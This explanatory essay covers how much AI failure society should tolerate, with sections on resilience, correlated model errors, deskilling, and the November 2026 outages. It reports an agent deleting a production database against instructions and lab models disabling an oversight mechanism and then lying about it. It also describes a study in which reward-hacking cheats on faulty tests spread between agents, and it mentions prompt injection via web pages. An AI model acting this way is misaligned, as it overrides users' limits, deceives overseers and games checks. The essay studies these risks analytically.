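# Accepting or absorbing AI failures: how much failure society should tolerate

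## The choice between living with AI failures and preparing for them

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system stops working, gives wrong output, acts harmfully, or is deliberately used to cause harm. All machinery fails at some rate. Aviation, nuclear power and the electricity grid have developed stated limits over decades on how often and how badly they may fail. AI is newer, and the people who now rely on it in offices, hospitals and government mostly have no such limits. They can accept the losses, try to prevent failures, keep AI out of the work where a failure would do the most harm, or arrange for the work to continue without the AI system and for someone to repair the damage afterwards. Each option costs money or gives up some benefit, and the right mix depends a good deal on the kind of failure.

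### Five kinds of failure

The simplest kind of AI failure is a service going down, which stops work but is visible to everyone. If a provider has a fault, for example, a shop's customer assistant stops answering until the provider fixes it. The outages of November 2026 were of this kind.

Wrong output is harder to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists an invented airline discount for bereaved passengers and legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents. It also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Users tend to trust an answer that sounds confident, so an error can spread before anyone catches it.

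An AI agent takes actions, such as changing files or buying things, with little or no human oversight, so its errors can do damage directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write phishing messages for each employee of a company in order to get into its files. An engineer might not call this a failure, since nothing malfunctioned, but the company is still harmed.

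Loss of human control is the most disputed kind of AI failure. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People can switch off an agent that has deleted a database, but they would no longer have that option in a loss-of-control scenario. Bengio and colleagues treat the severe scenarios as hypothetical and report that experts disagree widely about how likely they are. Laboratory experiments have shown early signs. In one, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

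A single failure can belong to more than one of these kinds. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page acts against its own user, the failure is both misuse and harmful action. Distinguishing the kinds still matters because their remedies differ. For example, a second provider helps when the first goes down, but doesn't help with a wrong answer that nobody has noticed.

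### Reliability, robustness and brittleness

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts a similar definition from an international standard. A claim that a system is "99% reliable" means very little without the time and conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance across a variety of circumstances, including ones the designers did not foresee. A brittle system works well under expected conditions but fails badly outside them. Rabanser and colleagues describe agents that fail when a database returns its columns in a different order, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of the usual "cancel my subscription".

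Average success rates don't show how predictable an agent's failures are. Suppose two agents each complete half their tasks. One always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. A user of the first agent can learn which tasks to keep for people. Rabanser and colleagues measure this predictability by running each task several times, taking the share of successes *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks using this and other measures, and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, even as accuracy rose.

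Prevention makes failures less likely, for example by testing a model before release or training it on inputs that tend to make it fail. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the available techniques lower failure rates but that none can yet ensure the reliability that critical domains require. Because some failures will still occur, what happens after them also matters.

### Two meanings of resilience

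Bengio and colleagues define resilience as how well a society's systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks and the harm they do. For example, multi-factor authentication helps an organisation resist cyberattacks that use AI. Dividing its network into segments helps it absorb an attack, because infected machines cannot reach those in other segments. Offline backups help it recover, and incident reports help it and other organisations adapt before the next attack.

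The shorter definition in the same document's glossary omits "resist", and resisting a shock is indeed hard to distinguish from prevention. One way to separate them is by what a measure acts on. Prevention acts on the AI failure itself, while resistance acts on what the failure leads to, and so belongs to resilience. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. The screening doesn't stop an AI system from explaining how to make a pathogen, but it may keep that failure from causing an outbreak.

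Outside such documents, people use "resilience" loosely. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, gathered views from more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree on a meaning. The term had several meanings even before people applied it to AI. The systems engineer David Woods (2015) sorted its technical uses into four groups, among them rebound after trauma, a synonym for robustness, and the opposite of brittleness. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he uses "robustness" for dealing with threats that are already understood and "resilience" for the ability to stretch when an event goes beyond them.

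*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) draws a useful distinction between stability, the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilience, the ability to absorb change and persist. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. By 1973, the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, had broken out six times since the early 1700s, destroying much of the mature balsam fir each time. These fluctuations make the forest very unstable, but they also allow the community as a whole to persist, because the fir crowds the spruce and birch between outbreaks and each outbreak gives those trees room to grow.

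*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) named two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists a disturbance and how fast it returns to its previous state. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts to a different state. Holling's example shows that steadier conditions can reduce ecological resilience. Wild herds in eastern and southern Africa grazed the grasslands in intense bursts, which maintained a mixture of productive grasses and deep-rooted ones that withstand drought. When ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle, output rose and the productive grasses took over. A drought that the old mixture would have survived could then turn the land to woody shrubs, more or less permanently.

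A hospital's AI triage service might always recover within ten minutes of a fault, which is very good by the engineering measure. But if the nurses who could triage without the service have since left, a week-long fault may be more than the hospital can withstand, and no number of ten-minute recoveries would have revealed that. Holling's evidence from grasslands does not carry over to hospitals, but the two measures do.

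*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it is, and adaptation, which can require giving up the old arrangement. A hospital that gets through an AI failure and afterwards keeps a paper procedure and two trained nurses on every shift is better off than before, even though it has not gone back to normal.

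### Accept, prevent, restrict or absorb

*Risk response*, a NIST glossary entry, gives computer security's standard list of responses to a risk: accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring it. Sharing and transferring, as with insurance, move a loss to other people without making it smaller, so they matter less for society as a whole. Mitigation includes both preventing a failure and softening its effects. If we separate those two and take avoidance to mean keeping AI out of a use, four responses remain: accept the loss, prevent the failure, restrict deployment, or absorb the failure.

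The argument for accepting losses is mostly about cost, and managers of information systems make it routinely. A security glossary by Howard, quoting NIST, describes a risk as acceptable because of the cost of countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues add that governments that act before they have enough evidence may entrench ineffective measures, but they also warn against waiting too long.

AI developers have put most of their effort into prevention. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that companies' policies for managing the risks of their most capable models concentrate on capability evaluations, conditions for release and limits on use. Mengesha considers this unbalanced because even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain everything, but still holds that prevention matters most for existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate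 Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple reason for this: rebuilding institutions cannot reverse extinction.

Restriction means withholding a model, releasing it to fewer people or barring it from certain jobs. According to Mengesha, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed by early 2026 to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards were missing. The argument for restriction is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can take such a release back. Bernardi and colleagues object that restrictions are blunt, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful not only to a bioterrorist but also to a student or a scientist working on a disease.

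Bernardi and colleagues are among the main advocates of absorbing failures, which they propose within a wider framework for adapting society to AI. They argue that as costs fall, more people can build a given capability, and controlling all of them becomes impractical and eventually undesirable. Training GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that resilience is more tractable than slowing AI down, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), which is technically uncertain. That may be right about the politics, but Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against AI risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*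 (2026) considers these measures most necessary where prevention is difficult, but concedes that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents.

The responses also depend on one another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* considers emergencies in which containing an AI system would mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, which would itself cause harm. Unless a country can run its payments and power supply without AI for a while, it has little practical ability to switch AI off and must rely on prevention.

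Society can accept the risk of AI failure by decision or by default. Howard's glossary describes an official procedure for accepting risk by decision, in which a senior manager authorises an information system and agrees to "explicitly accept the risk", given an agreed set of controls. That manager knew of the risk and weighed it, and people can question them when the system fails. Acceptance by default happens when nobody chooses. For example, a firm moves its telephone support to an AI agent and lets the old staff go without anyone asking what callers will do when the agent is down. The loss may be no larger than if the board had voted to accept it, but nobody has compared it with the cost of a fallback, meaning another way of doing the job. Mengesha finds something similar among AI companies, whose policies implicitly assume that prevention will succeed, so some of the critical conversations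 would take place for the first time in a crisis. It is hard to know how much of today's tolerance for AI failure is acceptance by default, because nobody records it.

### What a failure costs in a year

A decision to accept needs an estimate of the loss. The usual starting point is a product of three numbers:

expected yearly loss = failures per year × duration of each failure in days × loss per day

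Suppose a firm's AI service fails four times a year, for half a day each time, and each day without it costs the firm $30,000. The expected yearly loss is 4 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $60,000. If the firm accepts the failures, it budgets for that sum. Prevention that halves the number of failures reduces the loss to $30,000. A fallback that saves 60% of the daily loss, such as a few staff who can do the urgent work by hand, reduces it to $24,000, and both together reduce it to $12,000. The firm could also restrict its use of AI. Keeping AI out of the work that accounts for a third of the daily loss reduces the yearly loss to $40,000, but the firm also gives up whatever the AI would have earned there.

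The formula suits outages best. For wrong output, the duration is the time until somebody notices the error, which may be the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. For misuse, the failure rate changes as attackers respond to defences.

It also leaves out who bears the loss, since the $60,000 a year is only the firm's share. If each day of failure costs its customers another $90,000, two days a year cost them $180,000. A backup that ended the outages for $100,000 a year would cost the firm more than it saved, even though it would save the firm and its customers a combined $240,000.

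The product also doesn't show whether recovery is possible. If a failure happens once in fifty years and lasts 100 days, the expected yearly loss is again $60,000 (0.02 × 100 × $30,000), but the single occurrence costs $3 million and may put the firm out of business. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall average for a related reason: an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still get a respectable average. The loss from an irrecoverable failure, after which society cannot return to an acceptable state, has no end. The calculation therefore has no duration to use, and even a small yearly frequency gives no figure to compare with the price of a backup.

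## How reliance on AI makes a system fragile

The yearly-loss formula treats the number of failures, their duration and the loss per day as fixed, but all three can change as people come to depend on AI. A day without the AI system causes more loss once nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. A backup helps less if it shares a model or provider with the main system. If agents act faster than people can follow, or copy each other's mistakes, a small error can do a lot of damage before anyone steps in. A hospital or power grid can therefore become more fragile even as its AI becomes more reliable.

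### Losing the old way of working

When an AI system takes over a task, the people who used to do it get less practice. Some move to other jobs, and employers stop training new people. While the AI works, nobody has much reason to notice the loss of skill. Suppose a firm loses $60,000 a year to outages and could reduce this to $24,000 by keeping a few staff who can prevent 60% of the daily loss. If those staff get so out of practice that they prevent only 20%, the yearly loss rises to $48,000, even though the AI fails no more often than before.

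The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of the 648 after. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

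A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients probably still differed in other ways. The Budzyń study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study.

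A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The margin of error still allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial conflicts less with the Polish study than it first appears to. The studies also measured different things, since the Polish figure includes adenomas smaller than 5 mm, which are presumably easier to miss.

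Both studies looked at fairly mild reliance. The Polish centres switched the AI off on randomly chosen days, so their doctors kept practising without it. Neither study covers doctors who have used AI on every patient for ten years, or who trained with it and never learned to work any other way. Those doctors would matter most in a long outage. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe a similar problem in critical infrastructure, where they expect AI to gradually displace human workers and leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course.

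### The arithmetic of backups

If people can no longer take over, the obvious protection is a second machine. Two machines that fail independently, each with probability *p*, fail together with probability *p*². If *p* is 0.01, both fail together one time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that hit both units, such as a bug in software that they both run. Engineers call these common-cause failures. They take out both units at once with probability β*p*. Each unit also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)*p*, and the two units do so together with probability ((1 − β)*p*)². Adding these gives:

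probability that both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Even if only one failure in ten has a shared cause, the pair fails about eleven times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

Adding a third unit hardly helps. Three independent units would fail together one time in a million, but with β = 0.1 the rate stays at about one time in a thousand, because the shared causes disable all three. More reliable units do help, but they also make a calculation that assumes independence more misleading. If *p* falls to 0.001, the pair fails together about one time in 10,000, roughly 100 times as often as that calculation predicts.

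In practice, nobody knows β. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. Independence can be tested for ordinary software, and Knight and Leveson reported such a test in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it among themselves. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

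Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 127 times. Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

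The programs were short, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. The result also doesn't show that a second version is useless. At least one program failed on roughly 16,500 cases, and in more than nine in ten of those only one program failed, although a single poor program accounts for over half of these single failures.

Writing several versions of a program used to cost too much for most purposes. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models have made code cheap. How much reliability they gain will depend on whether the models make the same mistakes as each other.

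### Different models, the same mistakes

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In one set of about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options, two models choosing among those options at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Pairs of real models picked the same one 60% of the time on average. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

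This kind of agreement might only mean that some wrong options are tempting, and it doesn't show how often models fail together. Kohli (2026) measured that in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. People disagreed about many of the pairs, though, so the errors partly reflect differences from majority opinion rather than clear mistakes.

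Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Because the estimate is based on only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

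Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but someone without the answer key could not have known which model to believe.

Another natural remedy is to choose the second model from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

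probability that both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both failure rates at 0.01 and ρ at 0.1, the probability that both fail together is again about 0.0011. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation, so a buyer who chooses a backup mainly because it is different may do no better than one who chooses it for its accuracy.

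As models improve, they may make fewer errors, but checking one model with another may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. By the formula, both are wrong on 3.7% of questions. If their successors each err on 2% of questions, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 1.2%. Users are better off even though the correlation has doubled, but the second model now repeats 61% of the first one's errors, up from 37%.

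All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. The results make it plausible that many banks, for example, could misjudge the same borrowers in the same week, but none of these studies recorded anything like that in real use.

### Shared providers

Models that make different mistakes can still go offline at the same time, because they may run in the same cloud provider's data centres. Two AI products from different companies may also use the same underlying model. A customer who buys two products might not discover what they share until both stop working.

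Sharing a provider can make outages harder to cope with even when the average loss stays the same. If 100 firms each lose two days a year to outages, they lose 200 working days in total whether or not they share a provider. With separate providers, the outages are scattered across the year, and a customer whose bank is down can usually pay with a card from another. If all the firms share one provider, they all stop on the same two days, and the customer has no working alternative.

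Noam's *Into the next generation of digital protection* collects examples from ordinary computing, including a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers worldwide. Delta Air Lines had to reset over 40,000 servers by hand, cancelled more than 5,000 flights and lost $500 million. The update was not an AI failure, but an AI provider whose customers include several airlines could cause the same kind of loss.

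Critical infrastructure and AI can also depend on each other. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid and also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore take away some of the tools operators would use to end it.

Engineers describe outages by the average time between failures and the average time to repair. A service that runs for 200 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair is available 200/201, or 99.5%, of the time, which means it is down for almost 44 hours a year. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, applied this approach to OpenAI's status data. Such data are useful for the simplest failures, like the outages of November 2026. But a status page normally shows whether a service is responding, not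 whether its answers are right. And separate availability figures for two providers don't show how often both are down at once, which someone buying a backup needs to know.

### Tight coupling and normal accidents

Two parts of a system are tightly coupled if there is little time or slack to stop a failure in one from reaching the other. Speed is one cause of tight coupling. Suppose a clerk misunderstands a new refund policy and handles ten refunds an hour. If a supervisor notices after two hours, the clerk has made 20 mistakes. An AI agent with the same misunderstanding, handling 50 refunds a minute, would make 6,000 in the same two hours. People can't check every refund at that speed, and Noam expects other AI systems to do most of the checking.

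Recovery can be tightly coupled too. The internet company Cloudflare had a two-day outage in 2023 after a data centre lost power. Noam reports that when Cloudflare restarted its services, too many came back at once and overwhelmed the systems connected to them, which then failed as well.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common. Such systems are tightly coupled and also have what Perrow called interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. Several small failures, each harmless alone, can combine, and tight coupling lets the result spread before anyone works out what is happening.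 A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix problems. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators can generally understand what has gone wrong. Safety devices only partly help, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the theory to AI agents. Organisations are adding these agents, which are fast and sometimes unpredictable, to systems that were already complex. Jackson concludes that we should assume "a future of inevitable normal AI accidents".

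Interactive complexity seems to describe AI agents well. Tight coupling fits less well, because in software it is often a choice. Reactor operators cannot pause the physical process while they think, but a firm can make an agent wait for approval before it pays an invoice, limit how many invoices it pays in an hour, and keep the old version of every file it changes. An agent that drafts letters for someone to sign is only loosely coupled. Firms have a commercial reason to avoid these precautions, since each one gives up some of the speed they wanted from the agent.

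Many AI failures are also simpler than the accidents Perrow had in mind. When an agent deletes a database, or a provider's bad update halts its customers' operations, a single part has failed, and better testing might well have prevented it. Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often "inevitable" accidents will happen, and a society would prepare very differently for one a week than for one a century. Researchers who study aircraft carriers and air traffic control have long objected that well-trained organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents.

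### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up each other's bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. They could pass only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

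Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' code that showed whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, although the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test.

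Faulty tests are common, and it is normal to tell agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. But when agents' instructions included that statement, 30 of 68 cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 4 of 68 when it was left out. This interaction between a faulty test and an ordinary instruction looks a lot like Perrow's interactive complexity.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after the cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Unlike most common-cause failures, the cheating spread slowly enough to leave time to interrupt it. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings worked much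 less well after the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such an episode would start in real use. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and even among these the results varied widely. On the second problem that Vaid gave the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The agents in the networks all ran a single model other than Opus. If some had run Opus, the cheating might have stopped at those agents, so mixing models could help more against errors that spread than it seems to help against errors that models share.

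### Human error and older weak points

The work that AI replaces was never free of failure. People get tired and make mistakes, and they often make the same ones, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. They may do so less than models. On the sentence pairs for which Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, the human annotators were worth 5.8. Older systems also have single points of failure. If a small hospital has only one radiologist, nobody reads the scans when that person is ill, and an AI system could read them.

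AI makes a system more robust if it adds a second check while people keep doing the first. Suppose a doctor misses 20% of polyps and an AI tool misses 10%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 2%. If the AI replaces the doctor's judgement, the miss rate rises to 10%. That replacement can happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the colonoscopy video when they had an AI tool. A doctor who looks mainly where the AI points will tend to miss the polyps it misses, which is a common-cause failure in which one of the two units is a person.

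Even so, the benefits can easily outweigh the loss of skill on average. Zhou reports an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. If we take the Polish result at face value, reliance on AI lowers detection by 6 points whenever the AI is off. A clinic would then find more adenomas overall as long as the AI worked more than 6/(6 + 8), or about 43%, of the time, and almost any service works more often than that. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different patients and the loss of skill may not be real. The gain is also uncertain, because no randomised trial has yet shown that these tools reduce cancer or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in detecting the disease.

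On these figures, a clinic would be right to adopt the AI. It would also be worse prepared for a month-long outage than before, and it could not send its patients to neighbouring clinics if they used the same service.

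## What the outages of November 2026 showed

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, six large outages interrupted email, air travel, banking, a spy agency's internal network and some of Apple's services. Many people blamed AI at the time, but no operator has reported that an AI system failed in any of them. On present evidence, the outages were not AI failures, though AI may have contributed indirectly to some of them. They still show how much disruption a small fault can cause and how differently people judge it.

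### Six outages in six days

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software, failed for nearly 24 hours. According to Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), most users could not open their mailboxes and many received email late. Other services, such as Teams, mostly stayed online but lost features that depend on email. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries.

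Microsoft traced the failure to a defect it had introduced in a July update to the gateway servers that handle network traffic. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that the defect had no effect until November, when Teams traffic moved to other servers (a protective step called failover) while the gateways had 14% less capacity than usual. More than 80% of the affected servers then stopped responding. Suppose servers normally run at 80% of capacity. Losing 14% of them raises the load on the rest to 93%, and 10% more traffic raises it to 102%. Each server that fails then passes its work to the others, which fail sooner.

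At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps planes from taking off but lets those in the air land. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised old equipment. The network recovered once L3Harris, the contractor that operates it, blocked one site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and another in Amarillo, Texas. Flights resumed at about 8:15 p.m., four minutes before the FAA issued the advisory cancelling the ground stop (*ATCSCC Advisory*, 2026).

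The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, 9,082 of them by major airlines. It cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation, according to Silverman (2026), *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop*. AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas* puts the total at 16,000.

On Monday 16 November, technical problems disrupted United Airlines flights, and Chase customers had trouble using their accounts. United's outage lasted 15 hours, according to a news report linked in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). On Tuesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network, and Apple lost iCloud and other customer services. Wells Fargo customers also lost access to their money during the same six days. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects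 the operators' brief explanations. Chase cited a "technical issue", the NSA a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance, and Apple a faulty internal update.

### How one router stopped the country's flights

Three explanations of the ground stop have appeared since. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made worse. The next day FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a more detailed account, reported in the Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). He said technicians had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the main fibre line. The router then flooded a backup copper line with signals, which spread across the network.

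On 2 December the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and that its technicians in Arkansas were not properly equipped to watch for problems. The Associated Press's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) notes that this account differs somewhat from Bedford's. The router's maker had already said that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer".

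The explanations could all be true. A technician could have forced through a badly configured router that was also incompatible with older ones, and better monitoring could have caught the flood before it spread. Blame is harder to settle, because each company put the fault elsewhere, while Bedford accepted full responsibility and Duffy conceded that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. Duffy's department has asked its Inspector General to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, so the question remains open, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

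Backups were part of the problem in both of the largest outages. In one, controllers had trouble with both their primary and backup lines, which is a common-cause failure. In Microsoft's outage, the failover helped set off the collapse.

The FAA had reasons to think the work was safe. It did maintenance at major facilities overnight but allowed daytime work at remote sites, where it considered the risk low. In May, L3Harris (2026) described installing 150 to 200 new network paths a month with "zero operational disruptions". By mid-November the FAA had converted about 3,600 of its 5,170 copper connections, or about 70%. One serious failure in 3,600 would be a good record if each failure affected only one site. But nobody could tell from the rate of failed installations how far a failure would spread.

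There was a precedent in November 2009, when a configuration error in a router in Salt Lake City took down the FAA's flight-plan system for four hours, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* (2009). That router also failed to switch to its backup. Investigators traced the error to a technician at Harris, which later merged into L3Harris.

### Maintenance, patches or chance

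Officials say the outages were unrelated. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called them "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" of a connection. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, cyber policy specialist Adam Segal drew the same conclusion from the public evidence.

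A second explanation is that organisations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found. The *Washington Sun*, relying on three sources, reported on 18 November that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress this explanation (quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*, 2026). One congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems could handle. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check published the same day, rated two of the claims unproven and one misleading, because the FAA, the NSA and Chase's owner, JPMorgan, had given other explanations.

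Six days later the patching explanation gained a named supporter. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that real-time security patching driven by AI had caused the recent glitches at banks, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Moynihan is well placed to know how banks are responding to AI. But he does not run Chase, and attributing outages to security improvements is more flattering to banks than most other explanations.

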